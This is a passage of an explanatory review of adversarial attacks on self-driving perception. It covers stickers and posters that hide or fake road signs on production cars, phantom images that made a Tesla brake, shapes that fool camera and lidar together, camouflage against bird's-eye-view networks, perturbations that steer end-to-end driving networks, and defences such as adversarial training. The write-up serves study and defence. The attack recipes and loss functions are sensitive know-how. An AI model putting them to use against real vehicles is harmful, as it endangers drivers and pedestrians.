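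The researchers chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research networks in physical tests: the sticker group's 2018 attack, Zhao and colleagues' attack, and Jia and colleagues' attack. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. On the networks used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks hid signs in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

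The researchers computed each attack on two substitute networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave 30 combinations of three attacks, two networks and five pairings of car and sign. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car towards each sign three times on the empty roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

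| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker group | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

All six successes came from two combinations, which hid the stop sign from C2 every time. These were the sticker group's pattern computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' pattern computed on YOLOv5. The other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but the two figures measure different things because the original papers counted frames and Wang and colleagues counted drives.

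Transfer rates between research networks were poor predictors of which attacks would work on a car. The attack with the highest published rate never worked, even though it had apparently fooled the 2021 car, while the one with the lowest rate was among the two that did. Changing the substitute network also reduced successes on C2 from three out of three to none. An attacker who could not test patterns on the right model of car would have had little chance of choosing one that worked. Someone with access to C2 could have found a reliable pattern in an afternoon, since a full set of runs took little more than two hours per car.

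Three runs per combination are too few to rule out a moderate success rate. A pattern that works in 30% of drives would fail in all three runs about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed the outcome, because every approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign and the three runs of each combination always gave the same result. They could not do many more runs without the light changing.

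The low speed probably helped the cars detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so its cameras had about seven times as many frames in which to find the sign. A pattern that failed on the roof might work better at normal traffic speeds, but these tests cannot show how much better.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system. The evidence covers only four systems, and even two systems on the same roof could give opposite results. The team informed all manufacturers, including C2's, but does not report whether any changed their software.

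### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues tested how long a car keeps a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time. C2 continued to display the stop sign until it passed the empty spot. The three cars displayed a speed limit only after passing the spot, as they would with a real sign.

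In this design, called spatial memorization, the system stores the sign's type and position and deletes them only when the car has passed that position, however long that takes. Trackers in research systems keep a lost object for at most about three seconds. C1 did not have this design, and its stop-sign icon had disappeared by the end of the shortest wait, 20 seconds.

Hiding a sign is much harder when the car remembers signs it has detected. Once the car has detected a sign for long enough to store it, later misses make no difference. One second was always enough in this experiment, but the minimum may be shorter because shorter times were not tested.

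However, spatial memory cannot explain the differences between the cars. The attacks fooled only C2, which has spatial memory. No pattern fooled C1, which lacks it, probably because the patterns did not transfer to C1's network. For C3 and C4, the dashboard does not show whether a pattern failed in every frame or hid the speed limit for most of the approach and then allowed one detection.

Memory also makes the two successes on C2 more impressive, because each pattern had to prevent a lasting detection throughout an approach of about 22 seconds, and did so in all three runs. These patterns worked better on C2's stop-sign function than expected from their published transfer rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the system may use an older network, but they could not check either explanation.

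### Scoring attacks on a car with memory

Suppose a car can detect signs from 30 metres away, and a pattern works in every frame from 30 to 15 metres but in none after that. Its frame-level success rate, averaged over distance, is 50%. If the pattern is meant to hide a stop sign, the car detects the sign in the second half of the approach and stores it, so the attack succeeds in 0% of drives. If it is meant to make a false sign appear, the car stores the false sign in the first half, and the attack succeeds in 100% of drives.

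Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest detection time needed to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) stretches of road, each long enough for the car to store a sign. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second that needs half a second, each stretch is 5 metres long, and an approach of 30 metres has six. If researchers have measured a success rate fᵢ in each of n distance bands, the system-level rates are

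$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

SysHA is the chance that a hiding attack succeeds in every stretch, and SysAA is the chance that an appearing attack succeeds in at least one. An attack that succeeds in every stretch also succeeds in at least one, so SysAA is never lower than SysHA for the same frame-level rates. If each attack works half the time in each of five stretches, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

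The team then reprinted the three hiding attacks, filmed them outdoors on stop signs from up to 30 metres away, and scored them both ways. They did this for the network each original paper had attacked and for six other research networks.

| Attack | Frames hidden, known network | SysHA, known network | Frames hidden, six other networks | SysHA, six other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker group | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
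| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Including memory lowers the average for unknown networks from 39.1% to 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the failures on real cars.

Appearing attacks, by contrast, score higher on the new measures. Zhao and colleagues' hiding stickers were about three times as successful as their appearing poster when judged by frames on the known network. On the new measures, the poster scored 87.6% and the stickers 45.1% on the known network, and 64.2% and 12.4% on the others. Refinements to appearing attacks also matter less. Giving the sticker group's appearing attack separate parts for near and distant views, as in Zhao and colleagues' poster, raised its frame-level rate by 22 percentage points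 but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

The exact percentages depend on t, the time a car needs to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The scores in the table are averages over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For the sticker group's attack on the known network at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if t is one second and 2% if it is half a second.

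Multiplying the rates also treats the stretches as independent. With one stretch in each 5-metre band, the sticker group's rates multiply to 0.65%. If the failures at different distances happened in the same drives, the result could be as high as 10%, the attack's lowest rate in any band. The car tests suggest that outcomes cluster like this, since every combination worked either always or never. Clustering may also explain why two of the attacks have a higher SysHA on unknown networks than on the known one. A pattern that hides the sign from one or two of the six networks at every distance can raise the average even if it fails on the rest.

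For stop signs, a more important problem is that SysHA gives a very late detection the same weight as an early one, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. On the known network, Zhao and colleagues' pattern hid the sign in at least 99% of frames in every band beyond 15 metres, roughly the braking distance at 30 mph, though some of those misses might have happened with an unaltered sign too. Its SysHA is only 45.1% because the network often found the sign between 5 and 10 metres, when it would be too late for the car to stop at the line. The measure suits speed limits better, since a car can store a limit just before the sign and still apply it on time.

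### An appearing attack on two production systems

If the argument about memory is right, appearing attacks should do much better on production cars than the hiding attacks did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on two commercial systems in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two members of the team had also worked on the four-car study. DiffSign adjusts the inputs of a text-to-image generator until a detector recognizes a chosen sign in the picture, while a second term in the loss keeps the picture close to a description of something else, such as a cartoon figure. The picture is meant to pass for graffiti or an advertisement.

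The researchers drove each car past the printed picture ten times in each scenario, with the picture straight ahead or to one side. The attack was meant to make one car report a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning sign for children crossing. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and the team moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared in 97% of all runs.

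That rate is high for a transfer attack on an unknown network, especially compared with the 6.67% for hiding. It fits the prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the success is due to memory, because Ma and colleagues did not try an older appearing attack on the same cars and DiffSign was already strong in individual frames. In outdoor videos analysed with YOLOv5, the speed-limit picture worked in over 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop-sign picture worked in 85.4% of frames in sun and 47.8% at night. In a daytime comparison with six other detectors, its average success rate ranged from 64% to 100%.

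Another possible explanation is that the pictures simply look like signs. One version of the method starts from an image of a real sign and replaces part of it, and this version worked best for speed limits. Mistaking a close imitation for a real sign is a different weakness from detecting a sign in an unrelated pattern.

Two results suggest that resemblance to a real sign does not fully explain the attack's success. When Ma and colleagues removed the detector from the loss, the success rate in edited images fell below 1%. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. However, the team does not report driving the cars past a similar picture made without the detector, which would have been the most useful control. Only 41% of participants thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find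 it odd.

The observer recorded only what the cars displayed, and Ma and colleagues do not report that either car slowed down. To study the effect on driving, they placed stop-sign pictures in the CARLA simulator. The car stopped for DiffSign in all ten runs but never for Zhao and colleagues' poster, which the detector recognised only at close range. A false stop sign must be detected early enough for the car to react, and SysAA does not account for this.

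### From the icon to the brakes

Researchers have made production cars brake for things that were not there, but mostly with ordinary pictures instead of computed patterns. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, stopped in the middle of the road. In earlier experiments at night, the group had made a Tesla Model X stop for a projected image of a pedestrian, according to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020) describes how projected lane markings also led the car towards the oncoming lane.

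Accounts differ on how briefly the image can appear. Nassi and colleagues give 0.125 seconds for the stop sign that stopped the Tesla. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for a warning device made by Mobileye. Both times are well below one second, the shortest time a sign was visible in the memory tests, though those tests involved other cars and a different task.

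Unlike the DiffSign experiment, these tests show that a false detection can make a production car brake. They don't show that a computed pattern would have the same effect. The detector correctly recognized the stop sign in the picture, but the driving software failed to reject the picture as a flat image in the wrong place. Tesla declined to comment on the earlier findings because some of the tests had used an experimental stop-sign function, so the car was not in its normal configuration.

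The same kind of false sign had a much smaller effect on the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but cannot steer or brake, so the danger depends on whether the driver believes the display. In one demonstration, a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building, and the device in a passing Renault displayed 90 km/h instead of 30, according to Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a similar attack on the device using a false limit in a printed lottery advertisement.

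There is less evidence that hiding attacks cause wrong manoeuvres. In a preliminary test, *The Translucent Patch* (2020) put a plain red film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car no longer detected a stop sign. The film was not a computed pattern, and an attacker would need to reach the windscreen to apply it. In the four-car study, C2 failed to display the stop sign, but the researchers were testing its recognition function and did not report whether the car would have braked by itself if it had recognised the sign.

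Attacks on lane detection can affect steering more directly. A team at Tencent's Keen Security Lab found that stickers on the road could make a Tesla detect a false lane, but the team had not shown this in real driving when Morgulis and colleagues described the work. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) used a real vehicle to test whether other safety features would prevent a crash when an attack misled the automated lane centring. The vehicle collided in all ten trials. The collision warning sometimes sounded, but the automatic emergency brake never engaged, which the researchers attribute to cautious settings that prevent needless braking in normal traffic. The result concerns lane lines rather than signs or pedestrians, but it suggests that emergency braking may not prevent a crash caused by an error in another part of the driving software.

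Some studies use a production car without testing its software. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a Tesla Model Y drove towards signs treated with fluorescent ink, but it only carried a dashcam, and the researchers analysed the video with YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and other public networks. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle in front displays changing patterns to lead the victim to a destination the attacker has chosen. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in the CARLA simulator, but the physical tests used a small model car.

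All of these tests used cars or devices that warned a human driver or assisted one who was supposed to be watching the road. None used a robotaxi. Wang and colleagues could rent or borrow their cars and take them to an empty roof. Outside researchers can't do the same with a robotaxi, because its operator keeps control of the vehicle and its software.

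## Whether more sensors or end-to-end networks remove the weakness

Most of the attacks described so far target software that detects objects in images from a single camera. Many robotaxis also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Those sensors may still pick up an obstacle that the camera's detector misses. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector to attack. Either difference could mean that tests on camera detectors exaggerate the danger to real vehicles.

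### Which cars carry which sensors

Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, lidar and radar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo alongside Waymo as developers that combine several sensors. Tesla relies on cameras around the car, without lidar. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that major manufacturers have widely adopted such camera-based systems. Other consumer cars commonly add radar to a forward camera, mainly for cruise control and emergency braking.

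A car can check one sensor against another only on properties that both measure. Cameras record colour and lettering. Lidar measures shape and distance but captures little of an object's colour, and radar measures distance and speed at a coarse resolution, even in fog and rain. All three can detect a parked lorry, but only the camera can distinguish a 40 sign from a 60 sign. The results on altered speed limit signs therefore apply almost as directly to a car with lidar as to one without. A shirt that makes a camera-based detector miss a pedestrian still leaves the pedestrian's shape in the lidar data.

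A car can check signs against a stored map. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when its camera misses the sign, and it can treat a stop sign as suspect if the map has none there. But maps don't list pedestrians, and a car that always followed its map over its camera would ignore temporary signs at roadworks.

### When one sensor can outvote another

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines the finished results. According to *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), the software projects each three-dimensional lidar box into the camera image and compares it with the camera boxes. If the IoU of a lidar box and a camera box exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two as one object. It then follows a rule for handling any box that has no match.

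With three sensors, the rule determines how many of them an attacker has to fool:

| The car accepts an obstacle if | To hide a real obstacle, fool | To invent a false one, fool |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor reports it | all three | one |
| at least two report it | two | two |
| all three report it | one | all three |

Suppose a pattern hides a parked car from the camera's detector in 90% of frames, and the lidar's detector misses the car in 5%. If the misses are independent and the software accepts a box from either sensor, it misses the car in only 4.5% of frames. The same rule would accept a false detection from either sensor, so it reduces exposure to hiding attacks but increases exposure to appearing attacks.

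Early fusion combines the sensor data before any detector runs, for example by projecting every lidar point into the camera image. Feature-level fusion gives each sensor its own branch of the network and merges the branches' feature maps before predicting any boxes. In both designs, the network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor instead of taking a vote. Ordinary training data contains few cases in which someone has deliberately corrupted one sensor's input.

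Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only six that tested attacks on the fusion stage. Papers that report a successful attack on a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy but provide no evidence that it would stop the attack.

### A cone that camera and lidar both missed

Cao and colleagues tried to defeat late fusion, whatever rule it uses to combine detections, by hiding an obstacle from the camera and the lidar at once. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects lidar, and a laser aimed at the lidar had not been shown to fool a camera's detector. They therefore changed the object's shape, which affects both the light that reaches the camera and the points the lidar measures.

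The attack starts with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone one metre high, and moves each point of its surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. In every round, the software renders the object into a camera image and a lidar scan, runs both detectors and adjusts the shape to make both less likely to detect it. This is harder with Apollo's lidar detector, which first sorts the points into grid cells and computes figures such as the average height in each cell. These figures jump when a point crosses from one cell to the next, so they have no usable gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the test of whether a point lies inside a cell with a smooth approximation.

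| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Object inserted into 100 recorded street scenes | detected in all 100 | missed by both sensors in 91 to 100 |
| 75-centimetre cube on a real road, lidar only | detected in 84 of 99 frames | detected in 1 of 108 |
| Cone and road at 1:6.67 scale, camera and lidar | detected at 19 of 20 positions | missed by both at 18 of 20 |
| Simulated drives with Apollo at 30 km/h | 0 crashes in 100 | 100 crashes in 100 |

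The range in the first row covers three objects and four pairs of camera and lidar networks. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the attack's success depended on the computed shape. The attack also succeeded in over 95% of tests when the inserted cone was 5 to 35 metres away.

The physical evidence is weaker. The full-size test used only the lidar and an older version of its network, because the team lost access to the vehicle before it could test the camera. In the scale model, the cone was at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, too close for a car at normal speeds to stop in time. The crashes happened only in a simulator, where both detectors missed the cone in every frame, so no tracker could have helped.

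The attack also requires much more knowledge than a sticker attack does. Cao and colleagues knew the weights of both networks. Objects designed for one pair of networks fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time, but the four pairs combined two lidar networks with two camera networks, so many shared a network. An attacker who knows neither network would probably succeed less often.

Cao and colleagues expected that adding radar would make the attack harder but still possible, because an object's shape also affects radar. Khan and colleagues cite later work by Zhu and others on objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and get past redundancy checks.

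### When the camera misleads the lidar

Apollo's rule-based fusion keeps the sensors' data separate until the end. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, attacked a detector that uses feature-level fusion. They placed a computed object on the roofs of other vehicles in recorded scenes to try to hide those vehicles from the detector. A single object had to work on every vehicle in a dataset. They could change both its shape and its colours, but it could be no larger than about 1.6 metres across and one metre high.

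The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that the detector missed, on the public KITTI dataset and on XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities.

| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | nothing (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and lidar | lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and lidar | camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
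| Camera and lidar | both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| Lidar alone | lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |

The camera protected the combined detector well against an attack on its lidar branch, which succeeded about as rarely as a random object. But the camera was also easier to attack. On KITTI, the best attack on the combined detector succeeded about as often as the attack on a lidar-only detector, and on XENITH it succeeded nearly twice as often. With feature-level fusion, an extra sensor can therefore make a detector easier to fool.

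The rooftop object sometimes created phantom vehicles far behind the real one. At least one phantom appeared in 11.8% of the attacks on XENITH, compared with 4.2% for random objects. The network merges the branches by attaching image features to each lidar point according to where that point falls in the image, and objects at very different distances can fall on neighbouring pixels. With a focal length of 1,100 pixels, a point on a wall 60 metres away and 27 centimetres to one side of the line of sight is only 5 pixels from the object on the roof. Each image feature draws on a wide area, so the object can corrupt the features attached to that point. Small timing differences between the camera and the rotating lidar make it more likely that a point receives features from the wrong object.

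Several details make these rates less alarming for a driver. Tu and colleagues counted a vehicle as lost if no box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7, so some of these vehicles may still have had a slightly misplaced box that a planner would avoid. The objects existed only in edited sensor data. Objects computed on one dataset also worked poorly against a detector trained on the other, hiding 14.2% of vehicles in one direction and 12.6% in the other.

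Cameras are also the weak point when the other sensor is radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight kinds of camera perturbation and three kinds of radar perturbation. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded object detection and distance estimates, while the radar perturbations did much less damage. With late fusion, a separate lidar detector can still report an obstacle on its own, so an attacker who wants to hide one has to build a three-dimensional object. Colours alone may be enough against a car that merges its sensors early.

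### Several cameras, one view from above

A car without lidar can combine images from several cameras. Many current networks convert these images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features laid out like a map of the ground around the car. Detection, segmentation and planning can all use this grid. But the cameras mostly point in different directions, so a vehicle ahead may appear in only one or two images, leaving few other views to check a detection against.

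Lyu and colleagues computed a camouflage pattern for a whole car, an Audi, against BEVFormer, a widely used network that takes images from six cameras. They rendered each simulated scene twice, with the painted car and with no car, and optimised the paint to make the two grids as similar as possible. With simpler letters, their loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \left| B^{\text{car}}_i - B^{\text{empty}}_i \right|$$

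where B is the grid of features and M the part of the grid around the car. Restricting the loss to M was essential. The car covers only about 3% of the grid, and when the loss included the rest, irrelevant differences drowned out the signal and the paint had almost no effect.

In the CARLA simulator, average precision for the car fell from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191 with a camouflage pattern computed for the new design. Five earlier patterns, computed for single-camera detectors and reused unchanged, lowered it only to between 0.559 and 0.593. The new design therefore resisted the old patterns but not one computed for it. The new pattern also worked on networks it had not been computed for. Average precision in four other versions of BEVFormer fell from between 0.51 and 0.75 to between 0.29 and 0.38, and the car's IoU in three segmentation networks roughly halved.

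Unlike most work on painted cars, this study included a full-size test. The team stuck the printed pattern to a real Audi and photographed it with six cameras from various distances and angles. Four networks lost between 42% and 64% of the detections they had made with normal paint. With the most effective single-camera pattern, tested the same way, they lost between 29% and 43%.

That second range is surprisingly high for a pattern that had barely affected BEVFormer in simulation. Any bright pattern may make these networks detect the car less often, or the separate photo sessions may have differed in ways unrelated to the paint. A car covered in an ordinary bright pattern would have been a useful control. The difference between the two computed patterns, 7 to 22 percentage points depending on the network, is a more cautious estimate of what the new method adds.

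Many of these networks also keep features from earlier frames. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, point out that this memory can retain evidence of an object after an attack has suppressed it in the current frame. Two of the three detectors they attacked combine cameras with the current lidar scan and nine or ten earlier ones. Their method renders the altered object, a traffic cone, into the past data as well as the present. For the third detector, which uses only cameras, it also computes the gradient through every update of the memory, which hid the cone better than ignoring the memory did. An object that stays in the street appears in the past frames anyway, so an attacker has to do more computation to account for the memory but doesn't have to build anything extra. The cones existed only in edited recordings, and Cui and colleagues knew each detector's weights.

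*Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes adversarial objects computed without gradients, using only the confidence scores of single-camera and camera-lidar detectors. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights but still needs a detector that returns its scores, which a passing robotaxi does not do.

### What an attacker optimises when one network drives

In a modular system, an attacker can push a pedestrian's detection scores below a threshold, but the planner may still drive safely. An end-to-end driving network may have no bounding boxes or thresholds between the sensor data and its commands, so the attacker alters the image to push the steering or speed in a chosen direction. Optimizing the attack against the car's commands directly removes one reason that attacks on detectors failed in simulated drives.

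Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked steering and speed together. For each of the two commands, with simpler letters, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{\beta} \exp\left(-\frac{d\,\big(m(x+\tau) - m(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here m(x) is the network's command for the original frame x, τ is the perturbation, and d is +1 or −1 depending on whether the attacker wants a larger or smaller value. With the paper's β of 2, the loss is 0.50 when the command doesn't change. It falls to 0.18 if the command moves by 2 units in the desired direction and rises to 1.36 if it moves by 2 units the other way. The method adds up the steering and speed losses over all frames of a video and adjusts the weights of the two losses during the optimisation so that the easier target does not dominate.

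The tests used three networks and 14 short videos, half of them from real roads, with perturbations of at most 2 or 5 brightness levels. The table compares the resulting average steering error with that caused by DeepManeuver, an earlier attack on steering alone.

| Network | UniAda | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2° | 22.6° |
| CILR | 25.6° | 17.0° |
| MotionTransformer | 3.5° | 0.6° |

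Speed commands were wrong by an average of 11 to 22 km/h. An end-to-end design does not make a network immune to small changes in its input, but the effect depends heavily on the network, as the large gap between MotionTransformer and the other two shows.

Zhang and colleagues used the network's weights to compute a separate perturbation for each video, then added it to every pixel of every frame. An attacker would need to control the camera feed and know the scene in advance. Because the videos were recorded, the network's wrong commands did not affect later frames. A real car that began to drift would capture new images, and the network might then correct the drift or make it worse.

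### Bad camera images and intact lidar

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks in a closed loop in CARLA against Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end systems that use several sensors. The attacker had no access to either network and corrupted only the camera images. The first attack blurred the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added faint perturbations, limited to 4 or 8 brightness levels, that make detectors report ghost objects. The third drew coloured strips across the images to imitate electromagnetic interference.

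The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every fourth frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
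| Blur, every eleventh frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (bound of 8), every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Severe strips, every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Severe strips, every fourth frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Constant blur stopped both systems from driving safely, even though their other sensors still worked, because the networks had learned to depend on their cameras. Interfuser generally withstood the attacks better, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a built-in safety controller that restricts its commands. These restrictions also made it so slow in normal traffic that it ran out of time, which explains its score of 74.2 without an attack.

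The other results are too erratic to rank the attacks. Transfuser drove perfectly with severe strips in every fourth frame but scored 21.6 with strips in every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the nine strip settings, higher than with no attack. All tests used one simulated route of 1,130 metres, and each score appears to come from a single run, so one chance encounter with another car could determine a score. The blur is also more like blinding the camera than adding a computed pattern.

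The same paper proposes an attack detector, called AD², that works outside the driving network. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and each frame with the one before, on the assumption that an attack makes them inconsistent. It then labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. On 4,450 test samples from a route not used for training, it made no errors and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

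The detector's perfect score applies only to the three attacks it was trained to recognise. A method that looked for unusual images without training on the attacks could detect the blur, but it could not distinguish ghost objects or strips from normal driving. Sahu and colleagues assumed attackers who did not know about the detector, and left the car's response to an alarm, such as a safe stop, to future work. A printed object would be a harder test because it appears consistently in every camera and frame.

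### Planning networks and language models

A modular system can also contain a network that plans the path from a list of detected objects. In their live test on an Audi, Mohan and colleagues perturbed such a list and compared three planning networks. Even a one-step gradient attack added 1.8 to 2.9 metres to the error at the end of the path. Under the ten-step attack, a simple feedforward network did worst, and a transformer was only modestly better in some cases.

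Their bound of 0.05 applied to every number in the list, whatever it measured. For another road user's position in metres, a change of 0.05 is only 5 centimetres. But if the list gives the lane's curvature in the usual unit, one over the radius in metres, the same change turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore be appropriate responses to a very different road.

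Some of the newest driving systems are vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with a language model and output driving actions. These studies did not include any such models, and Lyu and colleagues call their robustness to camouflage a critical subject for future research. They note that these systems still rely partly on bird's-eye-view features, so a pattern that removes a car from the grid might also affect later reasoning. The language model's wider knowledge could help it detect the error, but it would have to work from image features that the pattern may already have changed.

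Nvidia combines a classical stack with a reasoning network. An attacker would have to mislead both or make the arbiter between them choose the wrong path. This should be harder than fooling one network, unless both rely on the same cameras or image features.

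## Defences and what they cost

Lidar, radar and the road-sign memory in some production cars make certain attacks harder, but carmakers did not add them for that purpose. Researchers have also designed defences specifically against adversarial examples. Some change how the detector is trained, while others clean the image first or check the output for contradictions. Nearly all these defences reduce accuracy on normal images, increase computing time, or both.

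### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images together with their correct labels. In the notation of Yan and Yin, slightly simplified, it looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is an attack. For each training image x, it searches for the altered image x′ with the highest loss, changing no pixel value by more than ε. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. Because the weights change after every batch, the attack has to be run again for the next one. If it takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, each update needs about 11 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. The finished network runs as fast as one trained normally, which makes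 the method attractive for cars.

With a detector, the inner maximum is harder to choose because the loss measures several kinds of error. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) defines one attack on the class loss and another on the position loss:

$$A_{cls}(x) = \arg\max_{\bar{x} \in S_x} L_{cls}(\bar{x}), \qquad A_{loc}(x) = \arg\max_{\bar{x} \in S_x} L_{loc}(\bar{x})$$

Here Sₓ is the set of images within the allowed distance of x. For a pedestrian whose true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the class attack might lower the "person" score from 0.92 to 0.10. The position attack might leave the score at 0.92 and move the box 20 pixels sideways, which lowers the IoU to 0.33. A network trained against the class attack may still fail under the position attack.

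*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors and analysed how a detector's classification and localisation losses interact. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) criticises earlier work for training against attacks on only one of these losses at a time, since greater robustness to one attack may reduce robustness to the other. Its own method computes the training attacks from both losses and YOLO's objectness loss combined.

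In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured the drawbacks of RobustDet, the method from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. They applied it to Faster R-CNN and tested it on BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. RobustDet replaces each convolution filter with a mixture of several filters that a second network selects for each image. The attack used in the test took 40 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels.

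| Faster R-CNN | mAP on normal images | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| RobustDet version | 19.8 | 6.2 |

The robust network lost a third of its accuracy on normal images, and under attack it reached only a fifth of the standard network's normal score. Even without an attack, its score for small objects, which include distant pedestrians, fell from 12.4 to 8.1. Chen and colleagues note that better training settings might improve both results. A carmaker would still have to weigh more mistakes on every drive against protection from a rare attack.

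Training against one kind of patch lowers accuracy on normal images less, but it also protects against fewer attacks. Wu and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, which lowered its mAP on normal images from 56.2 to 53.9. The success rates of three stop-sign attacks fell from between 70% and 85% of images to between 15% and 19%. But patches on people still worked in about two-thirds of images, roughly as often as without the defence.

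*SABER* (2025) reports a similar failure for BEVDet, a bird's-eye-view object detector. The researchers replaced 10% of its training data with images attacked by projected gradient descent and trained it for two more rounds. A three-dimensional adversarial object computed on the original network still substantially reduced the retrained network's accuracy. This was light adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence of how a network trained on such objects would perform.

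Much of the early robustness reported for segmentation networks was an artefact of weak tests. The adversarially trained PSPNet's score, for example, collapsed when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of ten. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, ran several strong attacks with many steps and found that a number of supposedly robust networks had no robustness. In their experiments, a network became reasonably robust only if it trained exclusively on adversarial examples, which reduced its accuracy on normal images.

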